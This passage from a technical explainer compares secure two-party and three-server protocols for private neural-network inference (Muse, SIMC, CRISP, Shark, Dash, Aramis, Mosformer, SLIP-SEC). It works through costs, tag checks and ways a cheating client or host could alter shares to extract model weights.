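| 1 | 4 | 7 | 38 | 38 |

The client multiplies each message by its place value and adds the results: 51 + 120 + 152 = 323, or 32 after wrapping. The server does the same with its random numbers and negates the sum: −(20 + 120 + 28) = −168, or 26 after wrapping. The two results add up to 58, the tag of 5. Similar pairs of messages give the parties shares of the ReLU's output and its tag.

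The client also has to know which of the two encrypted messages it can open. Each label contains an extra bit that points to the right one. The server assigns these pointer bits at random, so they don't reveal the digit.

In SIMC 2.0, Xu and colleagues moved more of the work out of the circuit. ReLU is the same as multiplying a value by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. Only finding the sign requires a circuit, so the parties do the multiplication outside it, on tagged shares. This shrinks the circuit by about two thirds.

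### How much traffic does each ReLU need?

Xu and colleagues report that almost 99% of Muse's communication comes from non-linear layers, and they give formulas for the traffic per ReLU in all three systems. In the table, κ is the length of a number in bits and λ is the security parameter, which is also the length of a label. The last column uses κ = 44 and λ = 128. Each AND gate in the circuit adds another 2λ bits, or 256 bits for λ = 128.

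| System | Traffic per ReLU, without the gates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | 190κλ + 232κ² | 1,519,232 |
| SIMC | 4κλ + 6κ² | 34,144 |
| SIMC 2.0 | 4κλ + 6κ² + 2κ | 34,232 |

For the 173,056 ReLUs in MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, this comes to about 33 gigabytes in Muse and 0.74 gigabytes in SIMC. The gates therefore make up a larger share of the traffic in SIMC. Fang and colleagues measured 2.1 gigabytes of online traffic for SIMC's ReLUs on this network, or about 97,500 bits per ReLU, so the gates probably account for well over half of that traffic. This explains why SIMC 2.0 was worth building, even though its formula without the gates is slightly longer. Xu and colleagues report that SIMC 2.0 reduces the traffic for non-linear layers by a factor of at least 1.3.

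SIMC 2.0 also made the linear layers up to 17.4 times faster, mainly by avoiding rotations. The parties can replace some of them by rearranging their unencrypted shares. On networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, SIMC 2.0 was 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast as SIMC overall.

### The cost compared with Delphi

Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that Muse's online phase takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as that of Delphi, the natural semi-honest comparison, and sends 1.4 times as much data. On MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, Muse's preprocessing took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's and needed about 20 times as much communication.

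Xu and colleagues give a less favourable estimate, that Muse's computation and communication are both at least 15 times Delphi's. Lehmkuhl and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this for communication but not for running time. The extra traffic would make Muse 15 times slower only on a slow connection.

General-purpose protocols that protect against malicious parties are much slower than Muse. On the same network, Overdrive, for example, took about 21 times as long as Muse for preprocessing and 8.6 times as long online. But Overdrive also protects the client from a cheating server.

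SIMC sends 23 to 29 times less data than Muse and is up to 11.4 times faster. If Muse sends 20 times as much data as Delphi, SIMC sends about 70% to 90% as much as Delphi, even though SIMC protects against a cheating client and Delphi does not. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it supports the claim in the SIMC paper's title that this protection comes "at Semi-Honest Cost". Chandran and colleagues also say that SIMC beats the best semi-honest system, though that claim probably doesn't cover Cheetah, which appeared at the same conference.

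A variant called SIMC++ moves most of the work into preprocessing. Its online phase takes as long and transfers as much data as Muse's, so for a client with time to prepare, its only advantage over Muse is faster preprocessing.

### A ReLU in one round

CRISP, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys. Neither key reveals the function on its own. Each party applies its key to the same public number, and the two outputs are shares of the function's value.

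The hidden value isn't public, so the parties first mask it. Suppose the value is 5 and the mask, which neither party knows, is 30. The client holds 62 as its share of the value and 12 as its share of the mask, and the server holds 40 and 18. Each party adds its two shares and sends the sum to the other. The client sends 74 and the server sends 58, so both learn that the masked value is 132, or 35 after wrapping. This reveals nothing about the 5, because the mask could have been any number.

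The keys encode a comparison with the mask, 30. Since 35 is greater than 30, they give the parties shares of 1 and −30. Each party multiplies its share of 1 by 35 and adds its share of −30, which produces shares of 35 − 30 = 5. For a hidden value of −3, the masked value would be 27, which is less than 30, so the keys would give shares of two zeros and the result would be 0.

A second pair of keys gives the same result multiplied by the secret tag key. The parties also hold shares of the tag key and of its product with the mask, so they can compute the tag of the original value as 31×35 − 31×30 = 155, or 58 after wrapping. Both computations use the same masked value, so they need no further messages. If the client adds 20 to its share, the masked value becomes 55 and the fresh tag becomes 96, which does not match the 58 from the linear layer.

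Each ReLU takes one round of communication and sends two 32-bit numbers online, or 64 bits in total. For 173,056 ReLUs, that is about 1.4 megabytes, which matches Fang and colleagues' measurement. They also state that 2¹⁸ ReLUs take about 2 kilobytes, but this must be a mistake, since 64 bits each comes to 2 megabytes.

The comparison is occasionally wrong. If the mask is 95, a hidden value of 5 is masked as 100, which wraps to 3 modulo 97. Since 3 is less than 95, the protocol returns 0 instead of 5. The chance of this error is the size of the hidden value divided by the modulus, so it is small with 32-bit numbers.

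Fang and colleagues compared CRISP with SIMC on a small digit-recognition network and on MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network:

| Network and phase | Data, SIMC | Data, CRISP | Time, SIMC | Time, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, preprocessing | 266 MB | 5 MB | 4.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Digits, online | 174 MB | 49 MB | 8.3 s | 4.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessing | 4,063 MB | 78 MB | 32.8 s | 16.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, online | 2,244 MB | 136 MB | 34.5 s | 22.4 s |

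CRISP and SIMC were both tested on a laptop processor over a local network. In the CIFAR-10 test, CRISP's ReLUs were only modestly faster, taking 1.58 seconds online compared with 2.14 for SIMC's. CRISP's advantage would be larger on a slow connection because it sends far less data.

### Who makes the keys?

Fang and colleagues report up to 94% less communication and up to 43% less time than SIMC, but these figures cover only the online phase. The table also shows savings in preprocessing, but those figures don't seem to include all the work of making the keys.

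Neither party can safely make the keys alone, because whoever makes them knows the mask and can subtract it from the public value to get the hidden one, here 35 − 30 = 5. The server could then work backwards from the first layer's hidden values to the client's input, or the client could use the hidden values to solve for the weights.

CRISP's protocol description assumes an ideal procedure that hands each party its key. Fang and colleagues suggest replacing this procedure with a trusted or semi-trusted third party, or with a joint protocol secure against malicious parties. A third party would be faster, but it must not collude with either side, the kind of assumption CrypTFlow2 was designed to avoid.

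CRISP's preprocessing traffic works out to about 450 bytes per ReLU. For a related and simpler kind of key, a formula from Xue, Li and colleagues gives 544 bytes per 32-bit key. The reported traffic is therefore about enough to deliver finished keys, but probably too low for a protocol in which the two parties generate them together.

*Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which two parties make and check keys without a dealer. A key for 16-bit inputs took 5.7 milliseconds to generate and 3.3 to check. At that rate, making and checking 173,056 keys one after another would take 26 minutes, compared with 16 seconds for all of CRISP's reported preprocessing. The checks would also add about 220 megabytes of traffic. CRISP would need longer keys, and more than one per ReLU, but the parties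 could make many at the same time.

That protocol also leaks a little information. A cheating party can deviate in a way that the other party detects only if a particular bit of the secret is 1, so the cheater learns the bit by seeing whether the other party stops the protocol. In 200 attempts, the other party detected the deviation in exactly the 105 cases where the bit was 1.

### Does SIMC leak the hidden values?

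Fang and colleagues also argue that SIMC can expose the inputs and outputs of its non-linear layers. A client that saw these values could solve for the weights of the linear layers in between, even though SIMC would detect an altered share.

Reusing SIMC's labels for a second inference would leak information through their pointer bits. Suppose the label for 0 has pointer bit 1, and the label for 1 has pointer bit 0. A client that sees pointer bit 1 learns nothing about the hidden digit, because the server could just as well have assigned the bits the other way round. But if the server reused the labels and the client saw pointer bit 0 in the second inference, the client would know that the digit had changed. It could then learn which pointer bit stands for which digit from a single query with a known hidden value.

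SIMC doesn't reuse labels, so the objection applies only if someone adds reusable garbled circuits, which let a client evaluate several inputs with one circuit. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are describing potential problems with specific optimisations, and that SIMC's security proof covers only the basic protocol. Their weight-recovery experiment took the layer inputs and outputs as given, so it didn't test whether SIMC reveals them.

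Reusing the labels would also be a mistake because SIMC uses them as one-time pads, which are safe for only one message. The objection is a useful warning to anyone who modifies SIMC, but it doesn't show a flaw in SIMC itself.

Fang and colleagues mention other optimisations that remove the pointer bits altogether. If these were combined with SIMC, the client could not tell which message to open. The protocol would then fail, but the failure would not leak information.

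### Weaknesses in CRISP's own tags

CRISP speeds up the linear layers by using CKKS, which can encrypt complex numbers. CRISP stores the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part. The value 5 with the tag 58 becomes 5 + 58i, and multiplying this by a weight of 2 gives 10 + 116i, so one encrypted multiplication updates both. The linear layers took 32% to 36% less time online than in SIMC.

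But CKKS gives approximate results, and the tag check works only on exact ones. Suppose a rounding error turns an honest client's 5 into a 6 while the tag stays at 58. The correct tag for 6 is 89, so the final check fails and the honest client gets no prediction. The server can't allow for small errors, because an error of 1 in the value changes the expected tag by the whole key. It also can't distinguish this rounding error from a client shifting its share by 1.

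The parties could avoid this by rounding every result to the exact whole number, if CKKS was precise enough. This would be difficult with ordinary software, because multiplying a 32-bit share by a 32-bit key gives a number of up to 64 bits, and the standard floating-point numbers that CKKS libraries usually take as input are accurate to only 53 bits.

Fang and colleagues don't describe such a rounding step, and their final check requires a total of exactly zero. They name CKKS errors as one likely reason CRISP is slightly less accurate than the original network on CIFAR-10 (81.56% versus 81.61%). They implemented each component separately and measured accuracy in a different framework, so their tests may not have revealed a conflict between approximate values and exact tags.

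Another problem is that tags are much weaker when the modulus is even. SIMC uses a prime modulus, but CRISP's experiments use 2³². With a modulus of 100, for example, shifting a value by 50 changes its correct tag by 50 times the key. If the key is even, this is a multiple of 100, so the old tag is still correct. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) puts a cheating party's chance of success at one half when tags use a power-of-two modulus in this simple way.

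Such a shift would let a cheating client pass a negative value through a ReLU unchanged, which is one of the tricks it needs to recover the weights. Modulo 100, for example, the hidden value −3 is 97. Adding 50 turns it into 47, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and adding 50 again after the ReLU restores 97. The server would notice at most about half of the attempts.

The known solution is to use longer numbers for the shares and tags than for the values themselves. By Wang and colleagues' formula, 50 extra bits reduce the chance of successful cheating to 1 in 2⁴⁴, so CRISP would need 82-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Fang and colleagues mention this solution, but their timings don't include it because they ran all their cryptographic computations with 32-bit numbers. The online traffic for a ReLU would rise from 64 bits to 164, still far below SIMC's. The larger numbers would also slow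 down the computation and make the keys longer.

**The last layer** seems to have no effective check. At the start of each linear layer after the first, the client sends three ciphertexts: one with the real part of its share, one with the imaginary part, and one with both. The server checks the tag using the separate parts but computes the layer using the combined ciphertext.

A client could therefore send the correct separate parts and add 1 to the value in the combined ciphertext. In most layers, the check at the next ReLU would expose this, because the value would no longer match its tag. But no ReLU follows the last linear layer, and the final check doesn't cover that layer's output. In the small network, adding 1 to the first hidden value would raise the score by 2, because that value's weight is 2. Fang and colleagues require the client to prove that it knows the contents of the three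 ciphertexts, but not that the contents agree. Requiring the client to prove this as well would close the gap.

Fang and colleagues also leave out a check from the protocol they adapted. Without it, a client can tamper with the tag key and learn whether a whole set of hidden values is zero by seeing whether the server stops. They argue that a whole set of zeros is very unlikely in a neural network. That may be true for ordinary inputs, but a cheating client chooses its own. The client would learn very little from each query, so this matters less than the other weaknesses.

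### Protection against both parties

In Muse, SIMC and CRISP, the tags protect the server but not the client, because the server knows the tag key and could change a value and its tag together. A client that needs protection from the server would need a system such as Conan or Fusion. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) uses function secret sharing to protect each party from the other.

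Protocols of this type split the tag key so that neither party knows it. Suppose the client holds 12 and the server holds 19, which add up to the key, 31. The parties have just revealed the masked value 35, whose tag is 31×35 = 1,085, or 18 after wrapping. The client's share of the tag is 50 and the server's is 65.

Each party multiplies the revealed value by its part of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. The client gets 50 − 12×35 = −370, or 18 after wrapping, and the server gets 65 − 19×35 = −600, or 79. These add up to 97, which wraps around to 0, so the value is correct. If either party had shifted the masked value by 20, the total would be −38 instead. A cheating party would need the other's part of the key to bring the total back to 0.

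The parties have to check a masked value before they rely on it, and each check takes an extra exchange of messages. Xue, Li and colleagues estimate that, over a connection with a 70-millisecond round trip, their hardware-based design would take 89.7 seconds to run the language model BERT-Base with the checks and 50.5 seconds without them.

Shark still needs someone to generate the keys. Xue, Li and colleagues describe it as relying on an outside dealer, who sends each party tagged keys and other random numbers. In Gupta and colleagues' published code, users generate the keys in a separate step before starting the two-party computation. A benchmark of that computation alone would therefore leave out the time to generate and send the keys.

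Sending the keys could take longer than the rest of the query. Xue, Li and colleagues estimated that, in a protocol of Shark's type, one BERT-Base query needs 37.6 gigabytes of keys and related material, compared with 17.1 gigabytes for a semi-honest system. At one gigabyte per second, sending this material takes 37.6 of the query's 43.9 seconds. They did not measure Shark itself, and their paper proposes a competing design. In that design, trusted chips make the keys on the spot, which reduces the estimated time to 3.8 seconds. But the chips have access to the inputs, so privacy depends on trusting the hardware.

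*LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the size of the keys. A comparison method with keys half the usual size already existed, but it was secure only against semi-honest parties, and Gupta and colleagues had written that nobody knew how to extend it. Zeng and colleagues found a way to add tags to it. LightShark is 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as Shark and needs 66.7% less communication for BERT-Base. If the estimated 37.6 gigabytes per query fell by the same proportion, about 12.5 gigabytes would remain.

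Shark and LightShark also run more complex models than the client-malicious systems. LightShark supports BERT and GPT models, while the published tests of Muse, SIMC and CRISP use image networks.

| System | Who may cheat | Method for ReLU | Who makes the keys or circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (2021) | Client | Garbled circuit, with labels only for a valid share | Server |
| SIMC (2022) | Client | Garbled circuit, with labels as one-time pads | Server |
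| SIMC 2.0 (2022) | Client | Garbled circuit for the sign only | Server |
| CRISP (2026) | Client | Function secret sharing | Third party or a joint protocol |
| Shark (2025) | Either party | Function secret sharing | Dealer |
| LightShark (2026) | Either party | Function secret sharing with shorter keys | Separate key generation, as in Shark |

### Extraction through valid queries

A tag shows that the client used the same number from one step to the next, but not that the client chose a reasonable input. No protocol could require a reasonable input without first defining one. The security definition used by Xue, Li and colleagues explicitly lets a party choose its own input freely. The client can therefore still send inputs designed to reveal the weights or fool the model.

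How much the tags help depends on the model. Without them, a cheating client that receives scores needs about 11,700 queries to extract ResNet-18. The tags force the client to follow the protocol, so it would need an attack that works within those rules, such as the one by Carlini and colleagues, which took 24 to 312 queries per weight on small networks. At that rate, extracting ResNet-18 would take between 280 million and 3.7 billion queries, if the attack worked on such a large network at all.

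CRISP's client receives the exact scores, which that attack requires. A server that returns only a label would also need tags for the comparisons that select the label.

For some models, the tags add almost no protection, because a client can copy the model without cheating. A few valid queries are enough to copy the laboratory's four-biomarker model, and a few hundred can be enough to copy a last layer that a company has trained on top of a public network.

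## Would a different protocol structure prevent the attack?

Tags catch a client that alters its shares, but the client still holds them. Other designs keep the hidden values away from the client or force whoever handles them to compute correctly. All of them still let a client extract a model through valid queries.

### Encrypting the whole computation

In the layered protocols, the client encrypts its shares afresh before each linear layer. This clears the noise that builds up in the ciphertexts, but it also gives the client a chance to alter the shares. With fully homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its input, the server computes every layer on encrypted numbers without the client re-encrypting anything between layers, and the client decrypts only the result. The client holds no shares between layers that it could alter.

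The difficulty is ReLU. Encryption schemes that pack many numbers into one ciphertext can add and multiply but can't directly compare, so the server has to replace ReLU with a polynomial. Squaring, as in CryptoNets, turns the small network's hidden values of 5 and −3 into 25 and 9. The score becomes 95 instead of 10, so the owner would have to retrain the network. A closer substitute for values between −5 and 5 is

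0.47 + 0.5x + 0.094x².

This turns 5 and −3 into 5.3 and −0.2, and the score is 9.7. But it turns a hidden value of 20 into 48. *Dash* (Sander, Berndt and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in Faster CryptoNets, a 2018 system whose polynomials worked best between −1 and 1. Polynomials with higher powers follow ReLU more closely, but they need more multiplications in a row, and each one adds noise.

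A technique called bootstrapping reduces the noise without the client's help. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of its secret key, and the server uses this to run the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a new ciphertext of the same number with less noise. Some schemes can also look up a value in a table during this step, which gives an exact ReLU for numbers of a few digits. Bootstrapping takes far more computation than an ordinary addition or multiplication, and a deep network needs it many times.

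CryptoNets was far slower than Gazelle, and Faster CryptoNets could compute only three layers before it had to hand some of the work back to the client. Sander and colleagues say this took hundreds of gigabytes of communication or more. Handing values back also lets the client alter them again. Among newer systems, Cheng and colleagues list NEXUS, from 2025, as running BERT and GPT models with homomorphic encryption alone and without retraining, but it assumes semi-honest parties.

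That assumption matters because a client can still send malformed ciphertexts. In a network shallow enough to do without bootstrapping, the noise in the final ciphertext depends on the client's original noise and the weights of every layer, so the earlier attack with abnormally large noise could still reveal something about the weights. With bootstrapping, the client could also supply a false copy of its key, and the server's refreshed values would then be wrong in ways that might depend on the weights. It is unclear how much a client could learn from this, but a security proof that assumes properly made keys would no longer apply. The server could demand a zero-knowledge proof, as Muse does, but would need one only for the input and the keys rather than for every layer.

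Polynomials also make shallow networks easier to copy without cheating. With squares instead of ReLUs, the small network's score is 38x₁² − 32x₁x₂ + 7x₂², and three queries are enough to find the three coefficients. The highest power doubles with each additional layer of squares, so a deep network has far too many coefficients to find this way.

### One garbled circuit for the whole network

Gazelle and Delphi use a separate garbled circuit for each ReLU, and the client can enter a false share into any of them. If the server garbles the entire network as one circuit, the client enters only its input to the network. The client then carries the labels from one layer to the next and can't replace a label with one for a different value.

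Ordinary garbled circuits handle multiplication badly because they work on single bits. Dash uses arithmetic garbling, in which a label stands for a number modulo a small prime. The garbler picks a secret number R for each prime and a random base label for each wire. The label for the value a is the base label plus a × R.

Suppose the prime is 7, R is 3 and two wires have the base labels 2 and 6. The label for a value of 2 on the first wire is 2 + 2×3 = 8, which wraps to 1. The label for a value of 1 on the second wire is 6 + 3 = 9, which wraps to 2. The evaluator adds the two labels and gets 3. This is the correct label for the sum of the values, which is also 3. The output wire's base label is 2 + 6 = 8, which wraps to 1, so its label for a value of 3 is 1 + 3×3 = 10, which wraps to 3. Addition therefore needs no encrypted tables, and neither does multiplication by a known number.

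To raise a hidden value by 1, a cheating client would have to add R to its label. The client doesn't know R, and real labels contain too many numbers for guessing to be practical. But the oblivious transfer that delivers the input labels must be secure against a malicious client. A client that obtained the labels for both 0 and 1 on the same wire could subtract them to find R, then shift hidden values wherever it liked.

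Dash is fast once the circuit is ready. On its version of MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.4 seconds with a graphics processor and 24 seconds without one. The online phase takes one round and 0.4 megabytes of communication, however deep the network is. These figures exclude the time to garble the circuit and send it to the evaluator.

But Dash doesn't hide the weights. The evaluator can multiply labels by a weight without a garbled table only if it knows the weight, so Sander and colleagues treat all weights as public. They argue that extraction attacks make it impossible to keep a model private in many settings. A laboratory therefore can't use Dash to stop a cheating client from stealing its weights, because the client would already have them.

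The server could hide a weight by garbling the multiplication itself, with one encrypted table entry for each possible input. Dash represents each number by its remainders modulo several primes. With the first seven primes, which add up to 58, each multiplication would need 58 entries of 16 bytes, or 928 bytes. MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network performs about 61 million multiplications, so the tables for its linear layers would take up about 57 gigabytes.

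The non-linear steps are also large, because a number's sign depends on all its remainders together. One exact sign test with seven primes takes about 1,170 entries, or 19 kilobytes, by the formula in the Dash paper. A ReLU needs one such test, and dividing the result by 32, as Dash does on this network, needs five more because Dash can only divide by two at a time. For 173,056 ReLUs, the total is about 19 gigabytes.

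The whole circuit would therefore be roughly 76 gigabytes, and the server would have to make and send a new one for every inference. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about ten minutes. SIMC sends 6.3 gigabytes for the same neural network, counting both phases. Garbling the whole network would prevent the attack, but adding tags to a layered protocol requires much less communication.

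### Hardware that signs every message

Trusted hardware can prevent false shares without changing the layered structure. In CrypTFlow's Aramis component, a chip on each party's machine computes every message that the party sends. The chip must run the right program, but it doesn't have to keep any data secret from its owner.

Before the run, each party obtains a signed statement of which program the other's chip is running, a step called remote attestation. In Intel's SGX, the hardware that Kumar and colleagues used, an Intel service provides these statements. The chip then does the following for each message:

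1. It checks the signature on the message that has just arrived, to make sure that the other party's chip computed it.
2. It checks that its record of the run so far is genuine.
3. It draws any random numbers the protocol needs, computes the next message from the record and signs it.

In the small network, the client's chip decrypts the share 62 and puts it in the record. The client can read the 62, which it would also see in an ordinary run, but it can't make the chip enter 63 into the ReLU protocol. If the client edits the record, the check in the second step fails. If it writes the message itself, the message has no valid signature. It also can't choose its random numbers dishonestly. The client can still choose any input, because the chip records whatever input it receives at the start.

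Kumar and colleagues prove that this makes any semi-honest protocol secure against malicious parties, provided that nobody can forge the signatures. Their threat model lets the attacker see all the code and data inside its own chip. Running the model inside secure hardware requires a much stronger assumption, because a leak there would expose the client's input or the weights. Sander and colleagues note that most attacks on such chips use side channels. With Aramis, a side channel would show the client only its own shares, which it is allowed to see.

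The signing key is the exception. A client that extracted it could sign any message and go back to altering its shares. The client owns the chip, so it could spend as long as it wanted trying to extract the key. Even then, the underlying protocol would hide the honest party's data as well as it did before, whereas a break of ordinary secure hardware reveals the data at once.

Adding Aramis made CrypTFlow's three-party protocol (2020) about three times slower, with almost no extra communication. Inference took 75.4 seconds instead of 25.9 on ResNet-50, and 112.9 instead of 36.0 on DenseNet-121. With Aramis, the protocol was 10 to 46 times faster on a set of digit-recognition benchmarks than one that used only cryptography to protect against malicious parties.

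The two-party results are more relevant to a hospital and a laboratory. Aramis added 25% to 54% to the running time in that setting, but Kumar and colleagues measured only small functions, such as comparing two 32-bit numbers, not a whole network. Some of the overhead in 2020 came from SGX's memory limit of 128 megabytes, which forced the researchers to split large layers. Newer server processors allow up to a terabyte, so the slowdown might be smaller today. However, Intel no longer offers SGX in consumer processors, so each client would need a server-grade machine.

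### Three servers and no client in the middle

In Mosformer, the client and the model's owner each split their data into shares and send them to three servers. The servers run the whole network and return shares of the result. The client takes no part between layers, so it can't alter anything there unless it controls one of the servers. Mosformer allows for this by assuming that one of the three servers may be malicious.

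An extra server makes cheating easier to detect, because two servers can hold each share. For example, to hide the value 5 modulo 97, its owner could split it into 20, 30 and 52, which add up to 102, or 5 modulo 97. The first server gets 20 and 30, the second gets 30 and 52, and the third gets 52 and 20. No server can work out the 5 from its two shares. If the first server later reports its 20 as 21, the report won't match the third server's copy.

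The third server also solves CRISP's problem of who should make the keys for function secret sharing. In Mosformer, two servers carry out a comparison with keys made by the third, and the servers take turns in these roles. A dishonest server could send bad keys, so the other two check them. The keys represent a list with a 1 in one secret position and zeros everywhere else, such as (0, 0, 1, 0). The two servers use their shares of the list to check that its entries add up to 1 and that the 1 is in the position that matches their other shares. A tag check on the results then catches errors a server introduces during the comparison.

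Cheng and colleagues ran Mosformer on BERT-base with 128 tokens and GPT-2 with 64, over a one-gigabit local network, and compared it with the two-party system BumbleBee on the same machines:

| Model | System | Who may cheat | Online | Preprocessing | Data in both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BumbleBee | Nobody | 185 s | None | 6.4 GB |
| BERT-base | Mosformer without checks | Nobody | 20 s | 323 s | 41.6 GB |
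| BERT-base | Mosformer | One server | 59 s | 548 s | 72.0 GB |
| GPT-2 | BumbleBee | Nobody | 124 s | None | 2.8 GB |
| GPT-2 | Mosformer without checks | Nobody | 10 s | 160 s | 20.6 GB |
| GPT-2 | Mosformer | One server | 39 s | 274 s | 36.7 GB |

The checks make the online phase three to four times slower but add only about 80% to the total time. Mosformer's online phase is about three times as fast as BumbleBee's, even though Mosformer protects against cheating. But when preprocessing is included, Mosformer takes about three times as long as BumbleBee on BERT-base, because it has to make and send so many keys. On a five-gigabit network, the total falls from 607 seconds to 135.

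In a semi-honest three-server system, a client that controlled one server could attack the weights by using that server to shift hidden values and reading the effect in the client's scores. Mosformer's checks would also detect this shift, and its servers would stop the computation.

Two dishonest servers would defeat it. In the example, any two servers together hold 20, 30 and 52, so they could add these up to recover the value. They could do the same with the client's input and every weight in the model, without altering a share, sending an unusual message or making a query.

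Renting all three servers from one cloud provider would add little protection, since one employee or one stolen password might give access to all of them. The servers need different operators, with separate staff and accounts. Ideally they also run different system software, so that a single flaw doesn't expose two of them. A contract can forbid the operators to collude, but nobody could detect the collusion.

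A hospital and a laboratory could each run one server and ask an outside organisation to run the third. Each would then depend on that organisation not to collude with the other. In a two-party protocol, the weights leave the laboratory only under encryption or as masked values, so by moving to three servers the laboratory would give up some control in exchange for protection against cheating clients.

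### When the host is the one that might cheat

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) is designed for a company that wants to run its language model on cheap machines that an attacker might control, such as customers' laptops, without having the weights stolen. It keeps a small part of the weights on a trusted machine and gives the rest to the untrusted host. Both machines see the user's input, so this is not secure inference, but the exchange between them has the same weakness.

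The method splits the weights of selected layers into a sum, W = C + D, where the trusted machine keeps C and the host receives D. It uses singular value decomposition to write each table of weights as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, and puts the few largest in C. In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten patterns from certain layers of a single block raised perplexity from about 10 to thousands. The host's part is therefore nearly useless unless an attacker repairs it with further training.

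If the two machines simply exchanged each layer's inputs and outputs, the host could collect enough of them to solve for the missing weights. The trusted machine therefore adds a random mask to the input before sending it. Suppose the small network's first layer is in the middle of a larger network, and its weights are split as follows:

| Output | Full weights | Trusted machine's part (C) | Host's part (D) |
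|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Second | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The layer's input is (2, 1). The trusted machine adds the mask (10, 20) and sends (12, 21). The host applies D and returns (−30, −12). The trusted machine has already applied D to the mask, which gave (−30, −10), and it subtracts this to get (0, −2). It adds its own part of the result, (5, −1), and gets the correct output, (5, −3).

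This is close to Delphi's linear layer and open to the same kind of shift. If the host returns (−29, −12) instead, the first hidden value becomes 6 and the final score rises from 10 to 12. The host receives the final output, so it learns that the next layer multiplies this value by 2, even if the trusted machine was keeping part of that weight secret. The 2024 proof covers only a host that follows the protocol.

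Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, add a check that catches a false result. In advance, the trusted machine draws two secret random numbers, say 4 and 7, and combines the rows of D in those proportions: 4×(1, −2) + 7×(−1, 0) = (−3, −8). The same combination of the host's answers should equal this row applied to the masked input:

- From the host's answers: 4×(−30) + 7×(−12) = −204
- From the masked input: −3×12 − 8×21 = −204

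The false answer gives −200, so the trusted machine stops. Modulo a prime p, a false answer has a 1 in p chance of passing one such test. With k tests on each of L layers, the chance of accepting a wrong final output is at most L/pᵏ. For 100 layers, a 32-bit prime and two tests per layer, that bound is about one in 180 quadrillion.

The check takes far less work than the multiplication it verifies, but preparing the masks does not. The trusted machine needs a new mask for every inference and has to apply D to it, which is the same multiplication the host was supposed to do for it. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this step takes a lot of computation. The trusted machine can do it in advance, so users get faster answers, but the company saves much less computation than the online figures suggest.

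SLIP-SEC doesn't need tags on the hidden values because the trusted machine holds D and the masked input, so it can test the host's answer directly. A laboratory could use the same low-computation check on a hospital's computer, but only if the hospital let it see the patients' data.
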